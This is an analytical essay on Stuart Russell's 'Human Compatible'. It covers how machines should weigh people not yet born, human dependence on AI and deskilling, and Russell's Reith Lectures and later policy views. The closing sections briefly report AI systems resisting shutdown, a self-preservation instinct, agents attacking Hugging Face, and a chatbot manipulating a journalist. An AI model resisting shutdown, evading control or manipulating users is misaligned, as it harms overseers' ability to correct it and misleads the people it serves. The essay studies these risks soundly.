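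Eckersley also denies that a machine can avoid the contradiction by learning from people instead of following a written rule. If a machine asked people to compare these populations two at a time, many of them would agree to every step, and their answers would form a cycle. To turn those answers into a single ranking, the machine would have to overrule some of them. Watching Harriet for longer will show Robbie whether she wants an aisle seat, but no amount of watching people will make their contradictory judgments consistent.

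Like Russell, Eckersley would keep the machine uncertain, in his case about which outcome is better, and he proves a lower limit on that uncertainty. Any consistent ranking must break at least one step in the circle. If a machine spreads its confidence over many rankings, the probabilities of breaking each step must therefore add up to at least 1. With four steps, one or more must have at least a 25 per cent chance of being broken. When a machine can't tell which option is better, Eckersley suggests that it might do nothing, look for an option that is clearly better, or ask people. He admits that none of these is ideal, and a machine that asks people can ask only those already alive.

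*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) proposes a different way to avoid the contradiction, based on work by Aliman and Kester. The contradiction arises only if a single ranking has to hold for everybody, whatever their starting point. People in a small, happy population may find it repugnant to replace it with a huge, barely happy one. But people who already live in a huge population could find the change to a small one repugnant, because it might require dying out or even genocide. These judgments no longer conflict if the ranking depends on how the people judging feel about the change. This describes real moral reactions well, but as a rule for machines it leaves the final decision to whoever is alive to react, without establishing whether they should have that authority.

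### Whether the concern of the living is enough

Russell could answer that a machine doesn't need a separate rule about the unborn, because it will look after them on behalf of the living people who care about them. In the example, let *c* be the weight that the living, taken together, give to each unit of later people's welfare. The policies are then worth:

A: 80 + 80c

B: 88 + 8c

C: 72 + 128c

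The machine chooses B if *c* is below about 0.11, A if *c* is between about 0.11 and 0.17, and C if it is higher. So even if the living give later people's welfare only a fifth of the weight they give their own, they still prefer the policy the total rule recommends. This helps the reply, since many parents would say they care about their children far more than that.

The weight *c* differs from the caring factor in Russell's formulas, which belongs to one person. Suppose each of the eight has a factor of 0.02 for every later person and cares nothing for the other seven. When the machine adds up their utilities, it counts each later person's welfare eight times at 0.02, so *c* is 0.16 and it chooses A. Now suppose each of the eight also has a factor of 0.1 for each of the other seven. Each living person's welfare then counts 1.7 times, *c* falls to about 0.09, and the machine chooses B. Later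 people lose out because the living care more about one another, even though nobody cares less about later people than before.

A machine might also find that people care more about future generations than their behaviour suggests. Russell says that people often harm the environment through short-sighted decisions that work against their own interests, and that a less myopic machine would help them adopt better policies (p. 175). If people act as though *c* were 0.08, but only because they don't think ahead, their real concern might be 0.15. A machine that allowed for this mistake would choose A instead of B. This is probably the best argument that concern for descendants is enough, but it works only if people have that concern.

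Living people may not care much about people in the distant future. The paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) accepts that serving living people can protect future ones if the living care about them or have a stake in their welfare. But it says these considerations probably weaken with distance, and concludes that concern for future people is better founded on the idea that they have value themselves. If everyone cares half as much about her children's happiness as about her own, and their happiness depends in the same way on that of their children, then *c* is 0.5 for the next generation and 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.06 for the three after that. The machine then chooses C if the later people in the example are children or grandchildren, A if they are great-grandchildren, and B if they are one generation further off.

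Policy D makes matters worse because, when it is available, the living prefer to have no successors unless *c* is at least about 0.19. A and B are then not the best choice at any value of *c*. This could change if the living separately wanted humanity to continue. If they don't, D raises the same difficulty as a peaceful handover to machines, because the living would be content with it.

Eckersley notices this problem in Russell's own method, and worries in a footnote that assistance games may already commit us to a view on which only existing people matter, because the games pool the preferences of existing agents. He mentions the danger of a "dictatorship of the present," in which the interests of people in the far future never affect a decision. That phrase is too harsh if *c* is above zero, since a big enough loss to later people could still change the machine's choice, although living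 people would decide how big the loss had to be.

### What happens when the children arrive

Even if living people care a great deal, the reply doesn't settle when a new person joins the list. Suppose *c* is 0.05, the machine chooses B, and the four children are born. They are now current humans, so it gives their preferences full weight. It then considers a project that would take 1 unit from each of the eight older people and give each of the four children 3. The older people would lose 8 in total and the children would gain 12, so the machine goes ahead. Before the children were born, it would have valued their gain at 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 and rejected the same project.

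A capable machine would foresee this. Acting for the eight, it would have a reason to commit their resources before the children arrived, or even to discourage them from having children. It would need no objective against children to do this, because it would be protecting the preferences it serves now from the ones it expects to serve later, much as a machine with a fixed objective protects that objective from its makers. Russell's objection to a constitution without amendments suggests that he would dislike this, but "current preferences of current humans" doesn't rule it out.

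Giving people some weight before they are born would remove much of this incentive. If the machine already gave the expected children full weight, their birth wouldn't change how it evaluated the project. But giving full weight to everyone who might be born brings back the choice between C and A, because the machine's decision would depend on whether sixteen people at 8 are better than eight people at 10.

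A designer might try to leave that choice to the public. Russell notes that his approach can accommodate people with different moral theories without declaring any of them correct (p. 319). Someone who believes in the total rule can prefer C for that reason, and the machine counts this among her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a person's preferences about her own welfare from her *all-things-considered* preferences, which include her moral views. A machine that simply asks people what they want may get a mixture of both. If it also gives later people a weight of their own, it counts them once for themselves and again for everyone who cares about them.

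Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against confusing the rule a machine uses to combine preferences with the goals of the society that uses the machine. A society could believe that future people matter as much as living people and still build machines that consider only living people's preferences, perhaps because it doesn't trust a machine to act for people who can't contradict it. It would then have to protect future people in other ways, such as by passing laws that limit what living people may ask their machines to do. So considering only living people's preferences can be a sensible rule for machines, even to someone who thinks it is a poor account of right and wrong.

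### Giving each theory a probability

Another response is to admit that nobody knows which rule is right and give each rule a probability. The machine then multiplies an outcome's value under each rule by the probability that the rule is correct, and adds the results. Suppose it gives the total rule probability *p* and the living-only rule probability 1 − *p*. Both rules count the living in full, and only the total rule counts later people, so each policy is worth the welfare of the living plus *p* times the welfare of those who come later.

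That is the same formula as before, with *p* in place of *c*. A machine that assigns a 15 per cent probability to the view that later people count fully will choose A. It would make the same choice if it were certain that only the living count and the living gave later people's welfare a weight of 0.15. So moral uncertainty can protect later people even when nobody alive cares about them.

Weighting the rules by probability can also give later people too much protection. Suppose policy C led to 16 million later people at 8 each instead of 16. Their welfare would total 128 million, so even if the machine gave the total rule a probability of one in a million, C would be worth 72 + 128 = 200, compared with about 88 for B. The total rule would determine the choice despite its tiny probability, because it assigns such large values to large populations. This calculation also assumes that a unit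 of welfare means the same thing under both rules, which a supporter of the living-only rule has no reason to accept.

Russell is sceptical of the whole approach and doubts that it makes sense to give moral theories probabilities as we do with tomorrow's weather (p. 226). Thanos, a film villain, kills half the population on the theory that everyone left will be more than twice as happy, and Russell asks how likely it is that he is exactly right. Because theories can differ so much in what they recommend, Russell concludes that people must work out which ones avoid unacceptable consequences before they make "such momentous decisions or entrust them to machines."

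This is a demanding condition. Russell says elsewhere that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe, but he treats this one as an exception. If Arrhenius's proofs are sound, every consistent ranking has some consequence that most people find unacceptable, so we could wait forever for a theory that has none. The condition is more reasonable if it covers only decisions meant to change the population's size substantially. People could make those decisions themselves and let machines work on roads and medicine, even though these also affect who is born.

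### Krill and great-grandchildren

Immediately after he raises the problem of people not yet born, Russell asks whether machines should also serve the preferences of animals, and he answers this question much more firmly. He argues that people already care about animals to some extent, so a machine that serves people will take that concern into account and will adapt if it grows. Anyone who asks for more than this wants people to build machines that care more about animals than people themselves do, "which is a difficult position to sustain" (p. 175).

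An endnote states the argument more exactly (p. 314). A designer could put animals directly into the machine's objective, weighted by how much people care about them. The machine would then act just as it would if it served only people. But if every living animal had equal weight, the result would "certainly be catastrophic." Antarctic krill outnumber people by fifty thousand to one, and bacteria by a billion trillion to one.

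The argument about animals could also be applied to the unborn. If a designer gives later people a weight equal to *c*, the concern living people have for them, the machine acts just as it would if it counted only the living and their concern. With any more weight, the machine would care more about future people than humans do. An expected future population of 400 trillion would outnumber the living by as much as krill do, and Bostrom's figure of 10^58 digital people would exceed the living by far more than bacteria do. Russell argues that human concern for animals settles whether the machine must count them, but he doesn't make that argument about descendants and leaves the question open.

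Russell could defend treating unborn people differently from animals on the grounds that the unborn will be human and his first principle is about human preferences. That is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the principle should stop at humans. A better defence comes from his remark that all people are utility monsters compared with rats and bacteria (p. 223), because people can gain or lose far more. A krill may deserve very little weight for this reason, but a woman born in 2150 will presumably suffer from thirst as much as anyone alive today.

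The argument that machines shouldn't care more than people do is also weaker than it looks, both for animals and for future people. People sometimes want to be held to a higher standard than they would keep on their own, as when they vote for a tax they would never pay voluntarily. If they wanted machines to give future people full weight, that would be one of their preferences, and the first principle would let the machines act on it. If they didn't, it would be hard to find anyone to build such machines, since only living people can build them. That is a serious practical obstacle to counting the unborn equally, but it doesn't show that they count for less.

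## Dependence on machines and the handing down of knowledge

In the last chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell considers what could still go wrong if researchers solved the problem of control. Criminals might build dangerous machines anyway. Or people might entrust so much of their knowledge and skill to well-behaved machines that they could no longer run their own affairs and became "gradually enfeebled" (p. 246). *Enfeeblement* is the loss of human skill and autonomy through reliance on machines that work as intended. An off switch doesn't protect against it, because people won't turn off a machine they can't live without.

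### A trillion years of lessons

On page 255, Russell estimates that more than a hundred billion people have lived on Earth and have spent about a trillion person-years, or ten years each, learning and teaching so that civilisation could continue. Every generation has had to learn everything again because books can store knowledge but only people could act on it. Machines can do both. Once they can run civilisation by themselves, people lose the practical reason to teach their children how to run it, and Russell thinks this would be very hard to reverse. He compares the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which people are passengers on an endless cruise run by machines.

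The figure of a trillion person-years overstates how hard the loss would be to repair. People spent most of that time relearning what their parents already knew. Teaching eight billion people again, at ten years each, would take 80 billion person-years, or 8 per cent of the total. The machines would still have the knowledge, and Russell expects them to make excellent tutors, so the main obstacle would be finding people who wanted to learn.

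Russell takes his warning from E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a vast Machine meets every human need. People understand less and less about how it works, and engineering turns into ritual. When the Machine begins to break down, nobody can repair it. The people alive then are plainly victims, so anyone who might live to see such a breakdown has a selfish reason to keep some engineers. On Russell's cruise ship, though, the machines keep working. He objects there that the passengers have lost their autonomy, even if they are safe and comfortable.

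### Why people would stop learning

Russell expects well-designed machines to foresee this. They would understand that people value autonomy and competence, and might insist that people stay responsible for their own well-being. But "we myopic, lazy humans may disagree" (p. 255) and overrule them. The machines would be easy to overrule because they defer to people, which is also what makes them safe. In *If We Succeed*, Russell describes how people could reach the same result through design. Because exertion is tiring, they might design machines that care a little less about humanity's long-term vigour and help a little more than they otherwise would.

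Russell calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which people acting separately use up something they all want to keep, here humanity's ability to look after itself. Suppose each of 1,000 people can learn a difficult skill that takes time and effort they value at 10. A learner gets 4 in enjoyment, and by making the community slightly more independent she also benefits each member, herself included, by 0.01. Her learning is worth 14 in total, more than the 10 she puts in, but only 4.01 of that goes to her, so she won't learn, and neither will anyone else. If they all learned, each would be better off by 4 + 10 − 10 = 4. Before machines could do the work, a wage worth 12 would have made learning worthwhile for her, whatever the others did.

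### What happened to doctors who used AI

Colonoscopy offers a small test of whether experts lose skills when machines help them. Endoscopists use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing 795 from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after.

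The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

Something other than AI might explain the drop, since the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences between the patients probably remain. She adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can affect how many growths they find. The average number of advanced adenomas,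 the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, treats this sort of before-and-after comparison as a reason for further study that can't establish how large or lasting a loss is.

A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

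| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest decline in performance.

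The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be encouraging if people stopped relying on their machines, but in Russell's scenario they don't. Both studies also followed doctors who had learned to do colonoscopies without AI, so neither can show what would happen to the generation Russell worries about, one that never learns at all.

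Sensible decisions could lead to dependence. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.1 points with AI and lose 6 without it, they detect more overall as long as they use it in at least 43 per cent of examinations. A hospital that cares about its patients would therefore leave the software on all the time, and would have little reason to notice the lost skill until the software failed. The actual gain may be smaller, because doctors in those trials may already have lost some skill by the time they worked without AI.

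### Russell's cultural remedy

Russell thinks the solution to enfeeblement is probably cultural rather than technical. He wants a movement to reshape people's ideals and preferences towards autonomy and ability, and away from self-indulgence and dependency. He compares it to ancient Sparta's military ethos and says it would mean "human preference engineering on a global scale" (p. 256). This is hard to reconcile with the extreme caution he urged eleven pages earlier, and with his rule that designers should not install anyone's values in machines.

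These positions don't directly contradict each other, since his rule applies to machines and their designers. A teacher who tries to change people's minds by campaigning for harder exams isn't breaking it. But Russell adds that we may need superintelligent machines to help shape the solution and put it into practice. Such a machine would be working to change the preferences of people who might be happy on the cruise ship.

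A machine could help without doing this if people already wanted to be more self-reliant. Russell argues that if Harriet wishes she wanted less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake and only needs help acting on that preference (p. 243). In the same way, a machine could help someone who wishes she had the patience to learn the violin. It could also, as Russell mentions, point out the long-term consequences of her choices (p. 244).

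If Russell is right that enfeeblement is a tragedy of the commons, people may not need new preferences. In the example above, all 1,000 people would vote for a rule requiring everyone to learn, because each would gain 4. Many countries already have such a rule in compulsory schooling. People would need different preferences only if they cared too little about their independence to vote for the rule, but then they would be getting what they wanted, and enfeeblement wouldn't be a tragedy of the commons.

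Russell's remedy is easier to defend for children. In *If We Succeed*, he notes that newborns lack the rich preferences of adults, and that people seem to absorb many of their preferences from those around them. Adults can't avoid influencing what children will want, and machines that never let a child struggle shape her preferences as surely as a Spartan upbringing would. Russell compares machines to parents who could tie a child's shoelaces but choose not to. He doubts that humanity will remain a child forever, partly because children can't switch their parents off, and he admits that nothing today resembles the relationship he has in mind.

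### Gradual disempowerment

Someone who decided to rely less on machines might also lack the means to do so. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry about dependence from individuals to economies, states and cultures. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the systems can't function without people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do most of this work, a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens.

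On this account, people can lose control without being lazy. A company that keeps human managers because its owners value human judgment may lose business to one that lets machines decide. Kulveit and colleagues also describe *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which people stop developing skills because they expect machines to replace them. A student who thinks AI will do the accounts by the time she qualifies has less reason to study accounting, and firms have less reason to train her. The resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to automate. Skills could therefore decline before machines are good enough to take over.

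Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, which limited the harm they could do, since ideas that ruined communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create and spread ideas would weaken that limit. This would make Russell's cultural remedy harder to achieve, because a movement for self-reliance would have to win people over in a culture that machines increasingly produced, against companies that profited from dependence.

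People might stay rich but lose their influence over the economy, or, in a more severe outcome, machines might outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend won't be enough. Russell's machines are meant to serve everyone, which would help, but he concedes that nobody would buy a perfectly impartial one. If companies buy machines that favor their owners instead, the competition will continue.

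Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out conflict. He thinks it treats technology as the main cause of social change and includes only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland's book on war and technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People who are losing their jobs and influence have good reason to organise before they lose both.

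Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that people might fail to, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. This is a reason to think resistance might fail, but not evidence that it would. Jedlička also says that they neglect how beliefs can change events, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. This criticism is less fair, because the anticipatory disinvestment they describe works in much the same way. His objection does make a quiet slide into dependence seem less likely, but it doesn't show that the future is safe, since he expects serious social conflict instead.

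### Whose loss it would be

Human knowledge might decline without provoking conflict. Suppose the machines never fail, nobody goes hungry, and each generation knows less than the one before but doesn't much mind. Russell would still call this a loss, and there are three ways to understand whose loss it is.

Dependence on machines might be bad because living people fail to get what they themselves want. Russell's wording supports this reading best, because he says autonomy and competence are important to "how we prefer to conduct our lives" (p. 255). A tragedy of the commons also requires people who would prefer a different outcome. This reading explains what is wrong for a parent who hates watching the schools empty, but not for a contented passenger born on the ship.

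The passenger may instead have lost something without knowing it. If she watched Russell's two films of a future life, she might choose the one in which people govern themselves, even though she has never missed doing so. Her machines should take that into account once she exists. But the people who stopped teaching did so before she was born, and if they didn't care about her, only the future-generations premise would make her loss a reason against their decision. The non-identity problem also arises, since she might never have been born if people had gone on teaching.

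It might instead be bad in itself for a civilisation to end, even if no individual is worse off. Russell comes closest to this view when he writes that a trillion years of learning would "in a real sense, be lost," because he doesn't mention anyone who loses it. But the machines would still have every poem and theorem, so the value would have to lie in people understanding them. A Spartan reform of the whole world would also end many existing ways of life, which is awkward for anyone who wants to preserve cultures for their own sake. Under Russell's first principle, machines would protect a civilisation only because people wanted it to continue.

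The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives living people a stronger reason to want that. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine they will live out their normal lives, but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. In another example, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no one comes after them. Scheffler thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they now do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, because its value to them depends on other people living later. If he is right, the prospect of having no successors harms people alive today. His argument is about what makes their own lives worthwhile, so it doesn't need the future-generations premise.

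It applies only partly to enfeeblement, because the passengers on Russell's ship do live after us. A cancer researcher can be satisfied if machines finish her work and later patients recover. But even if humanity survives, enfeeblement threatens work that needs people to carry it on. A fiddler who plays the tunes her grandfather taught her needs someone to learn them, and a mathematician who sees herself as part of a long tradition needs someone to continue it.

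In a reply published in the same book, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objects that many things, such as music and friendship, would be worth having even if nobody came after us. This seems right about listening to a tune, but less so about passing it on to the next generation. The philosopher Susan Wolf, who also replies there, objects that humanity will die out eventually anyway. People know this and carry on, so it isn't obvious why an earlier end should make their activities pointless. Scheffler's claim is also a conjecture about how people would react, which he doesn't test.

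The fiddler can answer Wolf that she needs pupils, and perhaps pupils' pupils, but not an endless line of them. If every generation felt as she does, the tunes could last indefinitely without anyone caring about the distant future. But people who care only about the next generation or two could also let the tunes disappear gradually. If each generation passed on 95 per cent of what it knew and barely noticed the loss, only 36 per cent would be left after 20 generations, or about 500 years. If machines took away people's skills within a lifetime, many of those people would mind, and their own preferences would be reason enough to prevent it. A decline this slow might never bother anyone enough to stop it, and the case against it would then need either the future-generations premise or the view that a civilisation is worth continuing for its own sake.

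## The Reith Lectures and Russell's later public statements

In the autumn of 2021, Russell became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures. In the book he had discussed even krill and people not yet born, but the lectures were four radio programmes of about an hour each, including audience questions, so he had to choose which reasons to give. His choices show what he expected to persuade the general public and may not reflect everything he believes.

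### A golden age for everyone on Earth

The first lecture, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, took its title from the Dulwich talk. According to BBC Radio 4's *The Biggest Event in Human History*, Russell covered the history of AI back to Aristotle, its definition, its successes and its risks. He kept close to the book. The World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a brief summary of the series, reports that he explained the standard model, set aside machine consciousness as irrelevant, and described a golden age in which AI gives "everyone on Earth" a respectable standard of living. In Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), a reviewer who attended quotes his warning that if people put the wrong objective into a superintelligent machine, "we create a conflict that we are bound to lose." Everyone who would enjoy the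 golden age or lose the conflict could be alive today.

The reviewer asks why anyone would want a single machine that can design bridges, cook dinner for a hundred and teach a child to read, when separate tools might do. Using separate tools would be a good way to avoid the problem if people stuck to it, but Russell's reasons for thinking a ban would fail are also reasons to doubt that people would.

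The same review includes an example about births from the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. Someone asks a machine to sell more fertility treatment, and it learns to encourage people to put off having children so that more of them will need help later. Some children will then never exist. But the harm is clear even without counting them, because a couple who wanted a baby at 30 and are paying for treatment at 40 have an obvious complaint.

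### Weapons and a ban Russell thought would work

Russell's second lecture, given in Manchester, was about weapons that find and kill people without human supervision. The book covers these briefly in a chapter on the misuse of AI. The danger differs from that of the coffee robot because the weapon does exactly what its owner wants. According to the World Socialist Movement's summary, Russell's main worry was that such weapons would become cheap and available to everyone. BBC Radio 4's *AI in warfare* mentions the fear of killing on a scale not seen since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People alive today therefore have ample reason to object to these weapons.

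He was optimistic about banning these weapons, and cited treaties on chemical and biological weapons, land mines and blinding lasers. Two years earlier he had thought a ban on research into human-level AI would be unworkable, partly because so much of the research happens on whiteboards. The two positions are consistent because weapons are products that armies have to buy and inspectors can recognise. His later proposals for AI in general also focus on products and hardware.

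The lecture annoyed some people who study warfare. In *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Scott complains that the BBC presented a campaigner as a neutral expert. Russell had helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about swarms of killer drones. He spoke for 74 per cent of the programme. By Scott's timings, ten audience members shared about seven minutes, though three who worked in defence had two thirds of that. Scott's stronger objection is that Russell ignored the military uses of AI most likely to spread, such as driverless supply trucks and software for planning battles. He adds that a country that did no research on autonomous weapons couldn't learn how to defend itself against them.

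An academic quoted in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military* says that Russell also left out the protection of soldiers and the militarisation of space. These criticisms show that the lecture was narrower than its title, *The Future Role of AI in Warfare*, but do little to show that a ban would be a mistake. Scott calls autonomous weapons a "currently non-existent threat," but also notes Russell's point that the Kargu-2 drone had already been used in Libya.

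### Keynes's grandchildren

In the third lecture Russell argued that AI would eventually reduce employment in almost every part of the economy. He used an analogy about paintbrushes that also appears in the book. If brushes were one hair wide, painting a house would take so long that nobody would hire a painter. Wider brushes make the work cheaper, so more people hire painters. But once brushes are wide enough, a few painters can paint every house, and the rest lose their work. Better technology can therefore create jobs for a long time before it destroys them. Russell said he knew of no near-term answer to the resulting inequality except redistribution.

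In BBC Radio 4's *AI in the economy*, Russell asks whether John Maynard Keynes was right that people are born to "strive." Keynes discussed this in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren," in which he looked about a hundred years ahead. By 2021, the future generation he had in mind was alive and mostly at work, so when Russell uses the essay, he is talking about his listeners' own jobs.

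Children and later generations do come up in *The promises and perils of AI*, an interview a few weeks after the lectures in which Pomeroy and a colleague at the World Economic Forum questioned Russell at length about work, social media and control. Russell asked what an automated world would have to be like for you to "want your children to go into" it. He was appealing to what parents want, so the concern here is for descendants. He also repeated the book's warning about enfeeblement, but didn't say whether the generations who never learn to run their civilisation matter for their own sake or because their parents care about them.

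In the interview, Russell also wondered whether a machine should act for "the present person or the future person," a phrase that could easily mislead. He meant one social media user before and after an algorithm has changed her opinions, and he never mentioned longtermism.

He was fairly hopeful about work at the time. He said that anyone who has hit a thumb with a hammer knows how it feels, and that this gives people an advantage over machines in jobs that consist of helping one another. Parents pay a babysitter $5 an hour and an orthopaedic surgeon $5,000, he said, because the surgeon knows how to mend a leg and hardly anyone knows how to bring up a child well. He wanted decades of research into how to improve other people's lives, so that such work would be worth paying for. By late 2026 he sounded much less sure. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he says that once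 machines do both physical and mental work, it isn't clear that there is a "third sector" in which people could earn a living.

### The new model on the radio

In the final lecture, in Newcastle, Russell presented the three principles. The programme page, BBC Radio 4's *AI* (2021), says that he found echoes of his new model in menus, market research and democracy. Each is a way of finding out what people want instead of assuming it, but only people who already exist can take part. Russell ended with the consequences of success for "our future as a species," which could refer to living people, their descendants or both.

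Neither this page nor the World Socialist Movement's summary mentions the book's question about how a machine should count people not yet born. Both are short, so this is weak evidence that Russell left it out. Both emphasize the off switch, and they state the claim more strongly than the mathematics supports. In the World Socialist Movement's version, a machine must "always" allow people to switch it off. Russell himself told Pomeroy that if people want to switch the machine off, "it actually wants to be switched off." The off-switch theorem holds only while the machine is uncertain and the person is right often enough, so listeners who heard only the simple version would expect more from the theory than has been proved.

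### From codes of conduct to a barrier

Russell's ideas about what governments should do changed considerably over the next five years. In the lectures, he expected businesses to have a strong financial interest in following his principles, because a disaster would bring bad publicity and large payouts. But companies also gain from being first, so he also wanted codes of conduct. Soon afterwards, he told Pomeroy that algorithms had had "a free pass for far too long." He compared them to medicines, which killed or injured hundreds of thousands of people before governments learned to regulate them.

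In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That July he testified to a US Senate subcommittee. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he supported licensing, third-party testing, a national agency and an international body. He also wanted companies to withdraw any system that broke the rules, and a kill switch for systems that broke into other computers or copied themselves. He said governments could make provably safe AI compulsory once researchers had developed it. In 2019 he had called such proof an aspiration.

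The kill switch departs from the book, where Russell preferred machines that want to defer to humans over machines with built-in prohibitions. By late 2026 he had gone further, and in *TI pioneer*, an interview for Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, he calls for a cryptographic stop code that a model couldn't crack, damage or delete when copying itself. This is close to the working shutdown button that Ryan Carey said no theorem could replace. It is a sensible precaution when companies don't train their leading systems as assistance games. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did what the switch was meant to stop.

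Russell now also supports limits on development itself. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its progress. Russell said in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that this amounted to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track," which a company could pass only by showing that its system was safe, as the makers of aeroplanes and medicines must.

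A barrier before release would come too late for some systems, such as the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which were still being tested. The comparison with aeroplanes also works only if regulators know what to test. Aviation has had a century to work that out, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence, let alone the proof Russell wants.

If no company could ever pass, the barrier would amount to a permanent ban, and people alive today would lose whatever AI might have done for their health. On the simplest version of Bostrom's arithmetic, in which AI adds 20 years to each life, such a ban would extend the lives of existing people on average only if the risk of extinction were above one third. To defend a barrier that stayed closed, Russell would need to argue that people care about more than years of life, that researchers will find a proof, or that the interests of later generations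 justify the ban.

Russell has a partial answer to his own argument about whiteboards. He told ERR that nobody can stop people from copying software, so the only way to control dangerous open models, which anyone can download and alter, is to build a lock into the chips they run on. But the money he expected in 2019 to defeat a ban is still there. He told the Senate that AI was worth at least $14 quadrillion, which he called "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward." He now supports restrictions he once thought impractical, but he hasn't shown that governments would keep to them.

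### Everyone alive and the word "forever"

In public, Russell usually describes the victims as humanity or the human race. He warns of catastrophic risks "up to and including human extinction" in his written testimony (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). Bove's *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* reported the same warning in February 2026. The word "extinction" alone doesn't show whether he means the deaths of people now alive or the absence of future generations.

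His examples are more specific. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he imagines machines that remove the oxygen from the air, or block the sun so that everyone dies within about 72 hours. The second example is physically wrong, because the oceans and the ground hold too much heat for the Earth to freeze in three days, but in both cases the people who die are the ones alive at the time. In the Mint report, a machine harms people by shutting down air traffic control, and they try to switch it off. It takes over the internet, which they can't shut down without wrecking supply chains and perhaps killing millions. The off switch still works, but using it would do too much harm to living people, whose own dependence on machines would have created the danger.

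Russell's forecasts for general-purpose AI have moved much closer. In the interview with Pomeroy he put the median expert forecast at around 2045, and said he was a little more conservative because he thought the problem was harder than people realised. Even after chatbots became popular, according to Freethink's *How to stop runaway AI*, he didn't think the tools of the day necessarily posed a significant threat to humanity. By late 2026 he was saying that artificial general intelligence was one to four years away. At current death rates, about 97 per cent of people alive now will still be alive in four years, so if he is right about the timing, nearly everyone at risk already exists. His earlier book would still give reasons for starting work even if he were wrong by a century, but its readers would then be acting mostly for people not yet born.

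Russell has also changed his account of what could go wrong. In the book, people give a machine the wrong objective. In 2023 he told senators that with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, nobody knows what the objectives are. In his written testimony, he explains that these models learn to imitate human writing, and that people write to persuade, sell or seduce. A model may therefore pick up such goals, and something in a conversation may activate one. His example is a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that spent pages telling the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife for it.

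This makes the King Midas problem harder, because engineers can't correct an objective they never wrote and can't find. But a goal that lasts for one conversation gives a machine much less reason to guard its off switch than the coffee robot has. In the later NDTV interview, Russell makes the considerably stronger claim that AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct" and believe that their existence matters more than people's. In the book he had treated self-preservation as a subgoal that needs no instinct, and the experiment in which models got around a shutdown instruction to finish their tasks fits that explanation at least as well.

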